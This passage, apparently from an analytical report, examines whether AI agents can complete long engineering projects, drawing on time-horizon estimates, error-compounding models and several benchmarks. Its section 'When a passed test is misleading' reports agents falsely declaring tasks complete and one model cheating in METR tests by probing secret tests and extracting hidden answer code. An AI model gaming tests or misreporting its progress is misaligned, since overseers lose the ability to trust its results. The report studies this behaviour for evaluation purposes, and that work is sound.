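An error that changes all the task times by the same factor doesn't affect predictions of hard tasks from easy ones. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, half an hour becomes one hour and eight hours becomes 16, but they are still four doublings apart. An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's more skilled participants had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, a task METR timed at eight hours might take an ordinary professional 16 hours, while a half-hour task still took half an hour, and the gap would be five doublings.

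### Whether capability has a natural unit

Item-response theory doesn't supply a unit of ability. Researchers can add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or rescale them all, without changing any prediction. METR uses hours to make the scale easier to understand, but the flat stretch shows that equal ratios of time aren't always equal steps in difficulty. Some critics therefore doubt that saying capability has doubled means much.

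This objection applies more strongly to claims about the pace of progress than to predictions about hard tasks. Whatever unit researchers use for ability, they can test a prediction that a model will pass 45% of eight-hour tasks by giving the model eight-hour tasks.

A bank often needs to predict which tasks a model will complete almost every time. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to detect. Under METR's formula with a *b* of 0.6, the 98% time horizon is about 90 times shorter than the 50% one, so a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours would reach 98% only on tasks of about eight minutes. That figure is a guess, because METR's curve fits very easy tasks badly. METR says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, to measure a 99%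 time horizon properly.

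## Whether long engineering projects are many short tasks in a row

Many engineering projects look like lists of smaller tasks. Moving a payments database, for example, includes writing data-access code, converting tables and adding tests, and agents already do many of these tasks well. Whether an agent that can do every step can also do the whole project depends on how often it fails at a step and how a failed step affects the ones after it.

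### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a project has *n* steps, an agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, the failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the project. The whole project then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*:

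*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success per step | Steps at which the chance is 50% | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 97% | 23 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 95% |

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps would almost certainly fail a project of 500 steps, which supports doubts that good results on routine work will carry over to projects. But an improvement of less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, would make the same project more likely than not to succeed. Sinha and colleagues argue that scores on short tasks can therefore make progress look slow while the length of task that models can complete is growing quickly.

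Real values of *p* for software work are still well below 99.9%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems. The model solved 97% of the problems that take a person between 15 minutes and an hour, and 90% of those that take one to four hours. At 97%, an agent would have an even chance of solving 23 problems in a row, which is less than three days' work for a person. The true success rates may be lower. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites research that attributes a substantial share of reported SWE-bench solutions to weak tests or to answers that leaked into the training data.

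It is also hard to measure *p* precisely enough to predict anything about long projects. An agent that succeeds at 97% of steps has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so a perfect score on 100 trials can't rule that rate out. Researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps or more. An agent at 99.8% can complete projects only half as long as one at 99.9%, but separating the two by two standard errors would take about 12,000 trials of each. Far fewer than one in a thousand of the test tasks could be faulty for these measurements to work. No benchmark of 500 problems comes close to meeting these requirements, so even when an agent scores very well on short tasks, it remains very uncertain how long a project it can complete.

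### The horizon residual

If an agent fails more often on long projects, *p*ⁿ might be the whole explanation, or something else might be going wrong as well. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to find out. Researchers first test the agent on each stage separately, starting each time from a state in which the earlier stages are correctly finished. They multiply these success rates to predict how often the agent should complete the whole project. Then they let the same agent do the project from start to finish and compare:

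horizon residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

A residual of zero means the prediction from the separate stages was correct. The residual is positive if the agent does worse than predicted and negative if it does better.

For example, suppose an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when researchers test the repairs separately. It should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, meaning the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

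Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why success can fall as projects get longer. First, there may be more steps, so ordinary errors add up even though no step is harder than before. Second, the steps themselves may be harder, for instance because long projects contain more ambiguous or specialised work. Third, earlier work may make later steps harder (history dependence), because the agent has left faulty code behind or has to read a long and distracting record of its own actions.

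In the example, the number of steps explains the fall from 80% to 41%. Harder steps can't explain the rest of the drop, because the researchers tested the same four repairs separately. The cause could be history dependence or some difference between the tests. In the separate tests, the agent may have had more time for each repair, or the starting point may have revealed the fault's location. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the residual as a reason for further experiments, such as clearing the agent's record of past actions partway through, and not as an explanation.

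Researchers can also calculate a residual for each stage, which shows where a problem appeared but not necessarily where it began. For example, a mistake in a database's structure may cause no trouble until somebody connects the application to it. The estimates require many complete runs. With 100 trials of each repair and 100 of the whole project, the 95% interval in the example would run from about 0.8 to 2.0. Nine-tenths of the variance would come from the complete runs, because only ten of them succeed. Peng and colleagues propose the procedure but report no new experiment. They found no existing study that had carried out the whole procedure, though several studies contain parts of it.

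### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether *p* stays constant, using a simple task that did not depend on planning or knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

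The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more a model made later, and larger models had the same weakness. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not, so the weakness was specific to particular models and training removed it, at least for simple sums. Among models that reason, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

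Faulty code is harder to ignore than a wrong number in a conversation, because later code has to run on top of it. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains have three bugs, and the fixes in each chain change some of the same code. The researchers tested seven models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. In one condition, the agent started each new bug from code that included the maintainers' fixes for all earlier bugs. In the other, it had to continue from its own earlier changes.

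On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a corrected codebase and 36.5% when they inherited their own changes. The results for GPT-5.5 show where the difference arose:

| Bug | From a corrected codebase | On the agent's own earlier changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The later bugs were no harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5 fixed more of them when the earlier fixes were correct. In the simplest set-up, the seven models failed 663 times on second and third bugs when they inherited their own changes, but in 318 of those cases the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from the corrected codebase. Letting agents keep their full conversation from one bug to the next barely changed the average, although it helped GPT-5.5.

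The agents' chance of fixing an entire chain fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%, so the evidence that a project is more than its steps in a row is weaker than it looks. The simple model predicts about 20% for three bugs (0.589³), which makes the horizon residual only about 0.16, although this is a rough figure based on averages across models and chains. The whole-chain rate probably fell less because an agent that has fixed the first two bugs properly leaves little in the code to spoil the third fix. Inherited mistakes mostly turned chains with one failure into chains with two or three. *p*ⁿ was therefore nearly correct for a project in which every step has to be right, but history dependence made the damage much worse for a company that has to keep using a partly broken system.

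Some of these failures may not have been the agents' fault. In one chain, the maintainers' fix changed five files, but the bug report mentioned only two. The agent changed those two, and a test for a later bug failed because it depended on the other changes. An engineer given that report might have done the same. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, the earlier fix had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. They accept that nobody could have inferred some of the missing requirements from the earlier reports, but they think this affects only a small portion of the failures.

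A similar gap in another test is weaker evidence of history dependence. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents 26 programming tasks whose requirements grew and changed over five to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds when each began from a correct codebase. When it had to build on its own work, it earned 54.0% of the available credit, even though the researchers counted the best of four attempts at each round. But an attempt ended at the first failure, and every later round scored zero, so the *p*ⁿ formula would predict a gap even if history made no difference. For a task of nine rounds, it predicts about 33% of the credit from one attempt and 69% from the best of four independent attempts. The actual 54.0% lies between the two, and repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't independent.

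### Larger steps on one codebase

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, tested agents on steps much larger than a bug fix. They divided part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, such as moving to a new version of a database library. A milestone changed 27 files on average. Each milestone's score combined the share of new functions the agent delivered with how well it avoided breaking existing ones.

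Agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from the correct codebase. When they worked through a project's milestones on a single codebase, the best score among the 12 models tested was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These scores include partial credit, and no agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones.

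History dependence is the remaining explanation for this fall. Having more steps can't explain it, because the scores are averages per milestone, not the chance of completing a whole project, and would stay at about 80% if the milestones didn't affect one another. Harder steps can't explain it either, because the milestones were the same in both conditions. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept delivering new functions at a fairly steady rate but broke existing ones faster than they repaired them. An early mistake that an agent never repaired could lower its score on many later milestones.

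The 80% figure needs some caution because the researchers partly set it themselves. They ran strong agents on separate milestones and added missing details to the instructions until the agents typically reached 80% to 90%. The comparison is still fair because agents had the same instructions in both conditions, but engineers rarely receive instructions improved in this way. The fall from 80% to 38% is also not a horizon residual because, as Peng and colleagues point out, nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for a whole project. Such a prediction would have to account for which milestones depend on which.

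AI companies have since replaced most of these models. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tests newer ones by having agents build a program and then extend it several times. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests at 31.63% of the checkpoints, but only 16.33% when its earlier work also had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.59% and 14.29%, compared with 17.35% and 9.18% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models are therefore better at extending their own code, but they still fail at most checkpoints.

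Both of those figures come from agents working on their own code, so the difference between them doesn't measure history dependence. The standard is also strict. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 69.39% of checkpoints, so it usually got the main functions right and failed on something else. Telling agents to write cleaner code may not solve the problem. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), the paper on the test, better prompts made the first version of a program tidier but did not stop the code from getting worse as agents extended it.

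### Finding and repairing errors

The *p*ⁿ model may still be too pessimistic, because under it a single error makes the whole project fail. Everyone makes mistakes over thousands of hours of engineering, but people still finish long projects because they find and correct most of their mistakes. Uber's engineers, for example, caught errors in their ledger migration by comparing the old and new stores.

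It is easy to add repair to the model. If an agent catches and corrects a share *c* of its errors before they do any harm, its success rate per step rises from *p* to

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right at the first attempt, then catches and fixes nine-tenths of its errors, effectively gets 99.9% right. Its chance of success would fall to half after about 693 steps instead of 69. Good tests could therefore increase the number of steps an agent can complete as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. In METR's time-horizon results, success rates fall more slowly with task length than *p*ⁿ predicts. This could be due to repair, although differences between tasks of the same length would have a similar effect.

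There is some direct evidence that agents repair their work. Deng and colleagues tracked the tests that Claude Opus 4.6 broke and found that it later fixed some of them, but failures inherited from earlier milestones became more common as the projects went on. Across models, agents scored best when they tested moderately often and worst when they repeatedly edited the same files without running tests. This is only a correlation, since an agent may run more tests because it is already in trouble. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 tests its code as it goes and catches problems while it is still editing. It needed 3.8 rounds of editing, compared with 6.0 for Claude Opus 4.8, but these figures don't measure the share of errors it caught.

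That share depends heavily on the task. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside evidence, such as a test result. They also found that the software that runs a model's tools and handles retries often limits achievable task length more than the model does. Both findings suggest that engineers could help agents complete considerably longer tasks by giving them better tests and a way to undo their changes. These additions would help least with judgement tasks, which have no such tests.

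How late an error is discovered also matters. Stripe's engineers could reverse a faulty switch-over, but TSB's customers were already using the new platform when it broke down, and repairing it took months. A step can pass its own tests and still contain an error of this kind, so an agent may catch nearly all the errors that tests reveal but few of those that are hardest to repair.

The existing experiments provide little evidence of how much today's agents could gain from repairing faults. Shen and colleagues ended each attempt at the first failure because they wanted to measure whether agents could keep a codebase working, not whether they could repair a broken one. A better test of repair would leave a known fault in the code, let the agent continue for 20 steps, and record whether it found the fault and how much work it had to redo. If agents often recovered, complete runs could succeed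 more often than predicted from the separate stages, and the horizon residual would be negative.

### Dividing up the project

All these calculations begin after somebody has divided the project into steps. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the whole plan. In ChainSWE, agents received bug reports one at a time, in an order fixed by the project's history. In SWE-Milestone, a separate program released each milestone once the agent had finished its prerequisites. The researchers derived the instructions, which averaged about 1,350 words, from the finished code. SlopCode Bench lets agents choose how to structure their programs, but its designers decide what each checkpoint requires.

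In a payments migration, dividing up the work is a large part of the hard engineering. Someone has to decide whether to copy the old records before sending new payments to both systems, which steps must be reversible, and what evidence will show that a step is complete. These decisions help determine *n* and *p*. Peng and colleagues contrast 100 independent renames, where one mistake needn't affect the others, with a migration in which the database, the storage code and the application each depend on the one before. If an engineer decides early how the parts will connect, several people or agents can work separately and test each part by itself. An agent would then have a better chance of finishing, even if it were no better at individual steps.

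The list of steps may also be incomplete. An agent could have run every test on the TSB supplier's list perfectly and still missed faults, because the list reportedly left out one of the data centres. The *p*ⁿ model has no term for steps nobody thought of, or for a goal that turns out to be wrong. It also fits poorly when nobody can list the steps beforehand. An engineer looking for the cause of corrupted records chooses each check after seeing the result of the last one, and may need three checks or 300.

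Peng and colleagues suggest comparing two versions of the same project, one that gives the agent the stages and one that gives it only the goal. The difference in success would be a fair measure of how much the agent gains when someone else divides up the work. If that difference stayed large over several generations of models, even as they became nearly perfect at the stages, planning would be a good candidate for the work that stays with engineers. If the difference disappeared, people who expect engineers to keep doing the planning would need a reason other than models being worse at it.

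## How models perform on hard engineering tasks

Agents have now completed some projects that would take skilled people months or years, yet they still fail at others that look much smaller. To compare these results, we need to know how success was judged. Automated tests can check the work, a client or colleague can accept it, or experts can grade it when there is no agreed right answer.

### A proof and a compiler

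Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, showing that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A computer can check such a proof only after someone writes every step in a formal language. Mathematicians at Imperial College London began doing this in 2024 with five years of funding. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

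Writing a formal proof is much like programming. The agents had to produce a very large number of small, interdependent pieces, and a proof checker accepted or rejected each one. This is the best possible case for a long project, because the checker catches logical errors before they can spoil later work. A checker can't verify that a statement means what people intended, but this theorem fits on one line and involves only whole numbers, so anyone can confirm that the agents proved the right one. The job was extremely long, but its goal was exact and Wiles had already found the argument.

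A compiler, which turns a program into instructions that a processor can run, has no such perfect checker. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C in about two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000 in usage. The compiler, about 100,000 lines of code, could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the collections that Carlini tried.

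Carlini also listed the compiler's defects. It needed GCC, the standard open-source compiler, to produce one small part of Linux for ordinary PCs, and it had no reliable assembler or linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, much as happened in the SWE-Milestone tests. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed.

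In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, examined the compiler's code. He likened it to a competent textbook implementation and found no new ideas in it. He also thought some of its design choices served the tests more than C programs in general. The compiler is therefore poor evidence that agents can do novel engineering, but it is good evidence that they can complete long projects, because its 100,000 lines of code had to work together well enough to build an operating system.

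Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of only about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Cotra notes that agents did better than a naive reading of their time horizons would suggest on well-specified programs that would take people weeks or months, such as compilers and web browsers. The tests probably explain much of the difference. A compiler with thousands of tests gives an agent thousands of small, separate failures to fix, and the agent finds out at once whether each fix worked.

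### Making existing code faster

It is also easy to check whether someone has made a program faster, because the program must take less time and still pass its old tests. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) collected 498 tasks of this kind from nine popular Python libraries for data and scientific work. An expert had already completed each task. An agent received the whole library and a slow example program, and had up to three hours to find the cause of the slowness, change the code and work out which tests its change might break.

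For each task, the researchers divided the running time of the expert's version by that of the agent's version, so an agent that matched the expert would score 1. If the agent's change failed the tests, it got the score for leaving the code unchanged. The researchers took the harmonic mean over all tasks. The best of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225, so its versions took on average about 4.4 times as long to run as the expert's (1/0.225).

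A few bad failures can produce a score that low. Suppose an agent matches the expert's speedup on nine tasks but doesn't speed up a tenth, which the expert made 35 times faster. Its score is 10/(9 + 35), or about 0.227. The score alone doesn't show that Opus 4.5 did badly on most tasks. But Ma and colleagues report that most of the changes that passed the tests still left the code slower than the expert's did. Agents managed the easier cases but struggled with the harder ones. They tended to make small changes that suited the example program, while experts tended to restructure the code.

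GPT-5 mini scored less than 0.04 on this test, although it completed 62.6% of the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Both tests use real Python projects and automatic scoring. A model's performance on one kind of checkable task can therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on another, even within the same programming language.

The newest models in these results date from late 2025, and companies have released several generations since. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its agents perform on work inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. These tasks differ from those in SWE-fficiency, so the figures can't show how much models have improved on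 it, but they suggest that some performance-critical code remains difficult for agents a year later.

### Seventy-seven long tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of work. Its 77 tasks include debugging a processor design and reproducing published experiments, and a program scores all of them. Agents had three hours for each task and received partial credit for progress. A task counted as solved if the agent earned at least 95% of the credit.

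GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks, more than any of the other 14 models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32, and Kimi K3 came third with only 17. None of the models came from Anthropic. All but the two Gemini models used the same general-purpose software to run their tools, so better elicitation might produce higher scores.

The results depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra solved | GPT-5.6 Sol solved |
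|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a program from examples of its behaviour | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| All other tasks | 13 of 47 | 14 of 47 |

In a reconstruction task, the researchers take a working scientific or engineering program and run it with different settings. They show the agent six examples of what the program does and hold back three others for scoring. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way. It can't copy the examples, but it can compare its program with them any number of times.

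Twenty-four of the 77 tasks were not solved by any model. Half of those involved finding and repairing faults in a data pipeline, a series of programs that process data in turn, such as one that calculates heatwaves and droughts from climate records. There were 23 repair tasks in all, so just over half of them went unsolved. Repairs also made up eight of the nine tasks on which no model earned more than 20% of the credit. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is sustained debugging and repair, not a single missing step at the end.

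This could mean that agents won't soon be able to diagnose corrupted payment records. But many of the repairs also require scientific knowledge, and scientific tasks had some of the lowest scores overall. Thirteen of the 15 models managed to debug a processor design, more than solved any other task. Each software task was solved by at least one model, including moving an old application to an incompatible new version of a library and rewriting three Python libraries without any tests to work from. Repair may be hard for agents mainly when they don't know what correct results should look like.

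Some of the tasks that every model failed may also have been unfair because their instructions left out necessary information. Each task had a reference solution that earned full marks, but that only shows that someone who already knew the answer could complete it. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, check whether the instructions were sufficient, but a human expert solving the task from the same instructions would be more convincing evidence.

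More time helped some models a good deal, but it helped the best one, GPT-6 Astra, only a little. Across all 15 models, 42% of the solutions came after the first hour. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all of its solutions within an hour, and its average score on the tasks other than reconstruction rose only from 0.53 to 0.56 over the next two hours. It didn't seem to be running out of time on the tasks it failed, so a different approach or better information might have helped more than another three hours.

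Failures were also expensive. At list prices, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't. The true figures may be lower, because the estimate ignores discounts for text the model has already processed. A company that gives hard tasks to agents still has to pay for the failures, so the price to compare with a human engineer's is the price per solved task, including failures, which was $838 for GPT-6 Astra.

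### When a passed test is misleading

The agents also often declared tasks complete when they weren't. GPT-6 Astra typically first declared a task complete after seven minutes. On tasks it never solved, it declared completion 24 times on average, and the benchmark's software sent the work back each time. Across all models, 92% of completion declarations came from runs that never passed. That figure counts repeated declarations in the same run, so it overstates how often an agent's first declaration is wrong. But an engineer without a hidden set of tests would need another way to check the agent's work.

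Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its unfinished submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

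METR thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. Cheating also doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly. But it does make automatic scores less reliable on hard tasks, where they matter most, because shortcuts are more useful when the real task is hard. To address this, Li and colleagues checked successful runs for signs that the agent had reached the scoring software, and excluded any that showed them. Proof checkers leave much less room for cheating, so the Fermat result is more trustworthy than most benchmark scores.

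### Work that somebody has to accept

In an experiment METR reported in March 2026, open-source maintainers said they would have rejected about half of the AI-written bug fixes they reviewed, even though the fixes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the reasons were poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions.

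Maintainers don't always agree about what good code is, so METR also had them judge human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They rejected some of those too, and METR adjusted its estimate to account for this. The AI-written fixes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The AI agents couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, as human contributors can. Many of the rejected fixes might have needed only one more round of work.

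If an agent passes the tests on 80% of bugs and maintainers would accept half of those fixes, its useful success rate is 40%. The rejected fixes solved the technical problem but failed to meet standards that the tests didn't cover, so they weren't for the hardest bugs. Karpathy's agents failed in a similar way when they kept adding error handling he didn't want. A project could write down some of its standards or check them automatically.

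The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, 3D modelling, video, game development and data analysis, so engineering is only part of the work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the average was nearly 29 hours because some were very long. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

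In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Common problems included damaged files, unfinished work and poor quality. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success grew about 27-fold in just over a year. From late 2024 to late 2025, the odds of solving FrontierMath's maths problems grew about 33-fold.

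This result counts against the view that AI improves quickly only when a program can score the work. No test can establish that a client would like an animation or a floor plan, but a person can often tell in a few minutes whether it is acceptable. The freelancers' projects also came with a written brief and the necessary files, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required discussion with the client. The index is therefore better evidence about work that needs human approval than about work that nobody has specified properly.

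Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% also means it fell short on most of the projects. The newest models' time horizon for software tasks is about a working week, which would suggest success on more than half of these projects, since their median length is 11.5 hours. The lower result could come from the demands of drawing and video, from stricter standards, or from both. Progress in software doesn't automatically carry over to designing a bridge or a machine part, even if the work takes a person the same amount of time.

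### Tasks that require judgement

METR's capability update of 20 November 2026 compared checkable tasks with judgement tasks more directly. The earlier tasks had become too easy for the latest models, so Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones.

Progress on the checkable tasks was faster than ever. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, and at that rate the time horizon, about a working week, would grow roughly tenfold in a year. In January METR had estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over its whole record, which implies growth of a little under fourfold a year.

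One of the judgement tasks was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which is close to METR's own daily work. The designer has to choose what is worth measuring, prevent models from succeeding by a shortcut, and predict whether the results will be meaningful. METR's researchers scored the designs. A program can check that an evaluation runs, but not whether it is worthwhile.

Accounts of the result differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. But METR, as quoted by Newsroom America, describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These accounts are partly compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use. METR's wording doesn't support the claim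 that every model failed outright.

It also describes considerable progress in a year. The models may still be weak at designing evaluations, but if they faced a real limit, they should have stayed clearly below the bar for more than a year. Two verbal grades are much weaker evidence of a trend than a series of time horizons, though. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

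Models did worse than people on the other judgement task, which was to score philosophical arguments. METR had used a collection of rated conceptual arguments for this purpose before. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks, including this collection and a competition to train a small language model quickly. Unlike training speed, the quality of an argument has no obvious measure and depends on what competent readers think of it.

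Scoring arguments is very different from engineering, but engineers do something similar when they compare two designs before either is built. A model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one may also have trouble deciding whether to migrate a database. But the two abilities may not go together, just as bug fixing and optimisation didn't for GPT-5 mini. Sayash Kapoor, who like Narayanan expects engineers to keep making the decisions, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

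OpenAI's models also do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, so the gap isn't limited to philosophy or the design of tests. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to score them. But the employees' tasks were both harder and less verifiable, so we can't tell from this comparison whether difficulty or lack of verifiability caused the gap.

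### Difficulty or checkability

If difficulty alone decided the outcome, agents should have done worst on the largest jobs. If checkability alone decided it, they should have solved nearly every task that a program could score. The results fit neither rule, as these rough ratings show:

| Work | Length | Novelty | Missing specification | Difficulty of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
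| Formal proof of Fermat's theorem | Very high | Low | None | Very low | Complete |
| C compiler | High | Low | Little | Low | Works, with serious defects |
| Speeding up Python libraries | Moderate | Moderate | Little | Low | Late-2025 models far behind experts |
| Repairing data pipelines | Moderate | Varies | Some | Low for the organisers | No model solved 12 of the 23 tasks |
| Freelance projects | Moderate | Low to moderate | Little | Moderate | 41.3% acceptable |
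| Designing an evaluation of AI | Moderate | High | High | High | Borderline at best |

Length alone no longer seems to be a barrier. The two longest jobs in the table are among the clearest successes, although Anthropic chose to publicise them and may have tried others that failed. Low novelty and a complete specification helped in both cases. The evaluation task was novel, vague and slow to check, so we can't tell which of these caused its poor result.

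It also matters whether the agent can check its own work. Anthropic's agents could run the proof checker after every step, and Carlini's could run the compiler's tests. In the pipeline repairs, the organisers could check the output against hidden cases with known answers, but the agent had to work out for itself what correct output would be, which made the task closer to a judgement task for the agent. Many jobs in a company are like this. For example, an engineer needs to know that a payments system is broken before customers complain.

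This explanation fits the agents' success on reconstruction tasks, where they could compare their work with examples. But the reconstruction and repair tasks also differed in subject and probably in difficulty. A fairer comparison would give agents the same repairs twice, once with tests they could run freely and once without. Hidden tests would decide the score in both cases. If success fell sharply without the visible tests, engineers could help agents a good deal by writing better tests. If it hardly changed, the repairs themselves would be too hard for the agents.

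Checkability probably matters during training as well, because developers can use automatically scored tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, but cautions that it may not have sped up where answers are harder to verify. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems, even though that benchmark is also scored automatically. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working without outside tools, as models must on WeirdML V2, but adds that there is too little early data to be sure.

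Developers may therefore not have trained models on a task even when they could. This helps to explain why models can perform so unevenly across tasks that are equally easy to score. It also makes the capability version of the residue view harder to defend for such tasks, since a developer that decides they are valuable can start training on them. The freelance projects suggest that models can also improve rapidly on work that needs human approval. The view is easiest to defend for work that even a competent person needs months to evaluate, and none of these tests covers work like that.

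### What people contributed

The big successes all depended on people, though often on very few of them. In the Fermat project, mathematicians had supplied the theorem and a human-readable proof, and one researcher directed the agents. The agents did not have to decide which theorem was worth proving or discover why it was true. But turning a human proof into one a computer accepts is highly skilled work, and the mathematicians in London had expected it to take years.

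Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests and the surrounding software that kept them working. His hardest problem came when the agents tried to build Linux. Until then, each agent could fix a different failing test. Linux was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files in Linux, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. Different agents then ran into different bugs, and any failure had to come from the small set of files the new compiler had compiled.

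That was clever engineering, and tests of long projects usually come with this kind of planning already done for the agent. The method also depended on having a finished compiler to compare with. It wouldn't work for a system with no existing equivalent, but a bank moving its payments to a new database could use it, because the old system provides the right answers.

OpenAI describes a similar division of work in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model.

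None of this shows that the agents needed so much direction. Without his GCC trick, Carlini might have got a worse compiler, or the agents might eventually have found a similar trick. OpenAI's managers may set the priorities because models would set them badly, or because the managers want to keep control of the company. Peng and colleagues suggest comparing agents that receive a project's stages with agents that receive only its goal, which would help to settle this.

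One person directed dozens of agents in the Fermat project, and Carlini directed 16. Both could rely on a check that already existed or was easy to build. In Uber's ledger migration, the engineers had to discover what to check. An agent could probably have written the offline comparison that covered the older records, but first somebody had to notice that the project needed one.

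## How the line between easy and hard tasks moves

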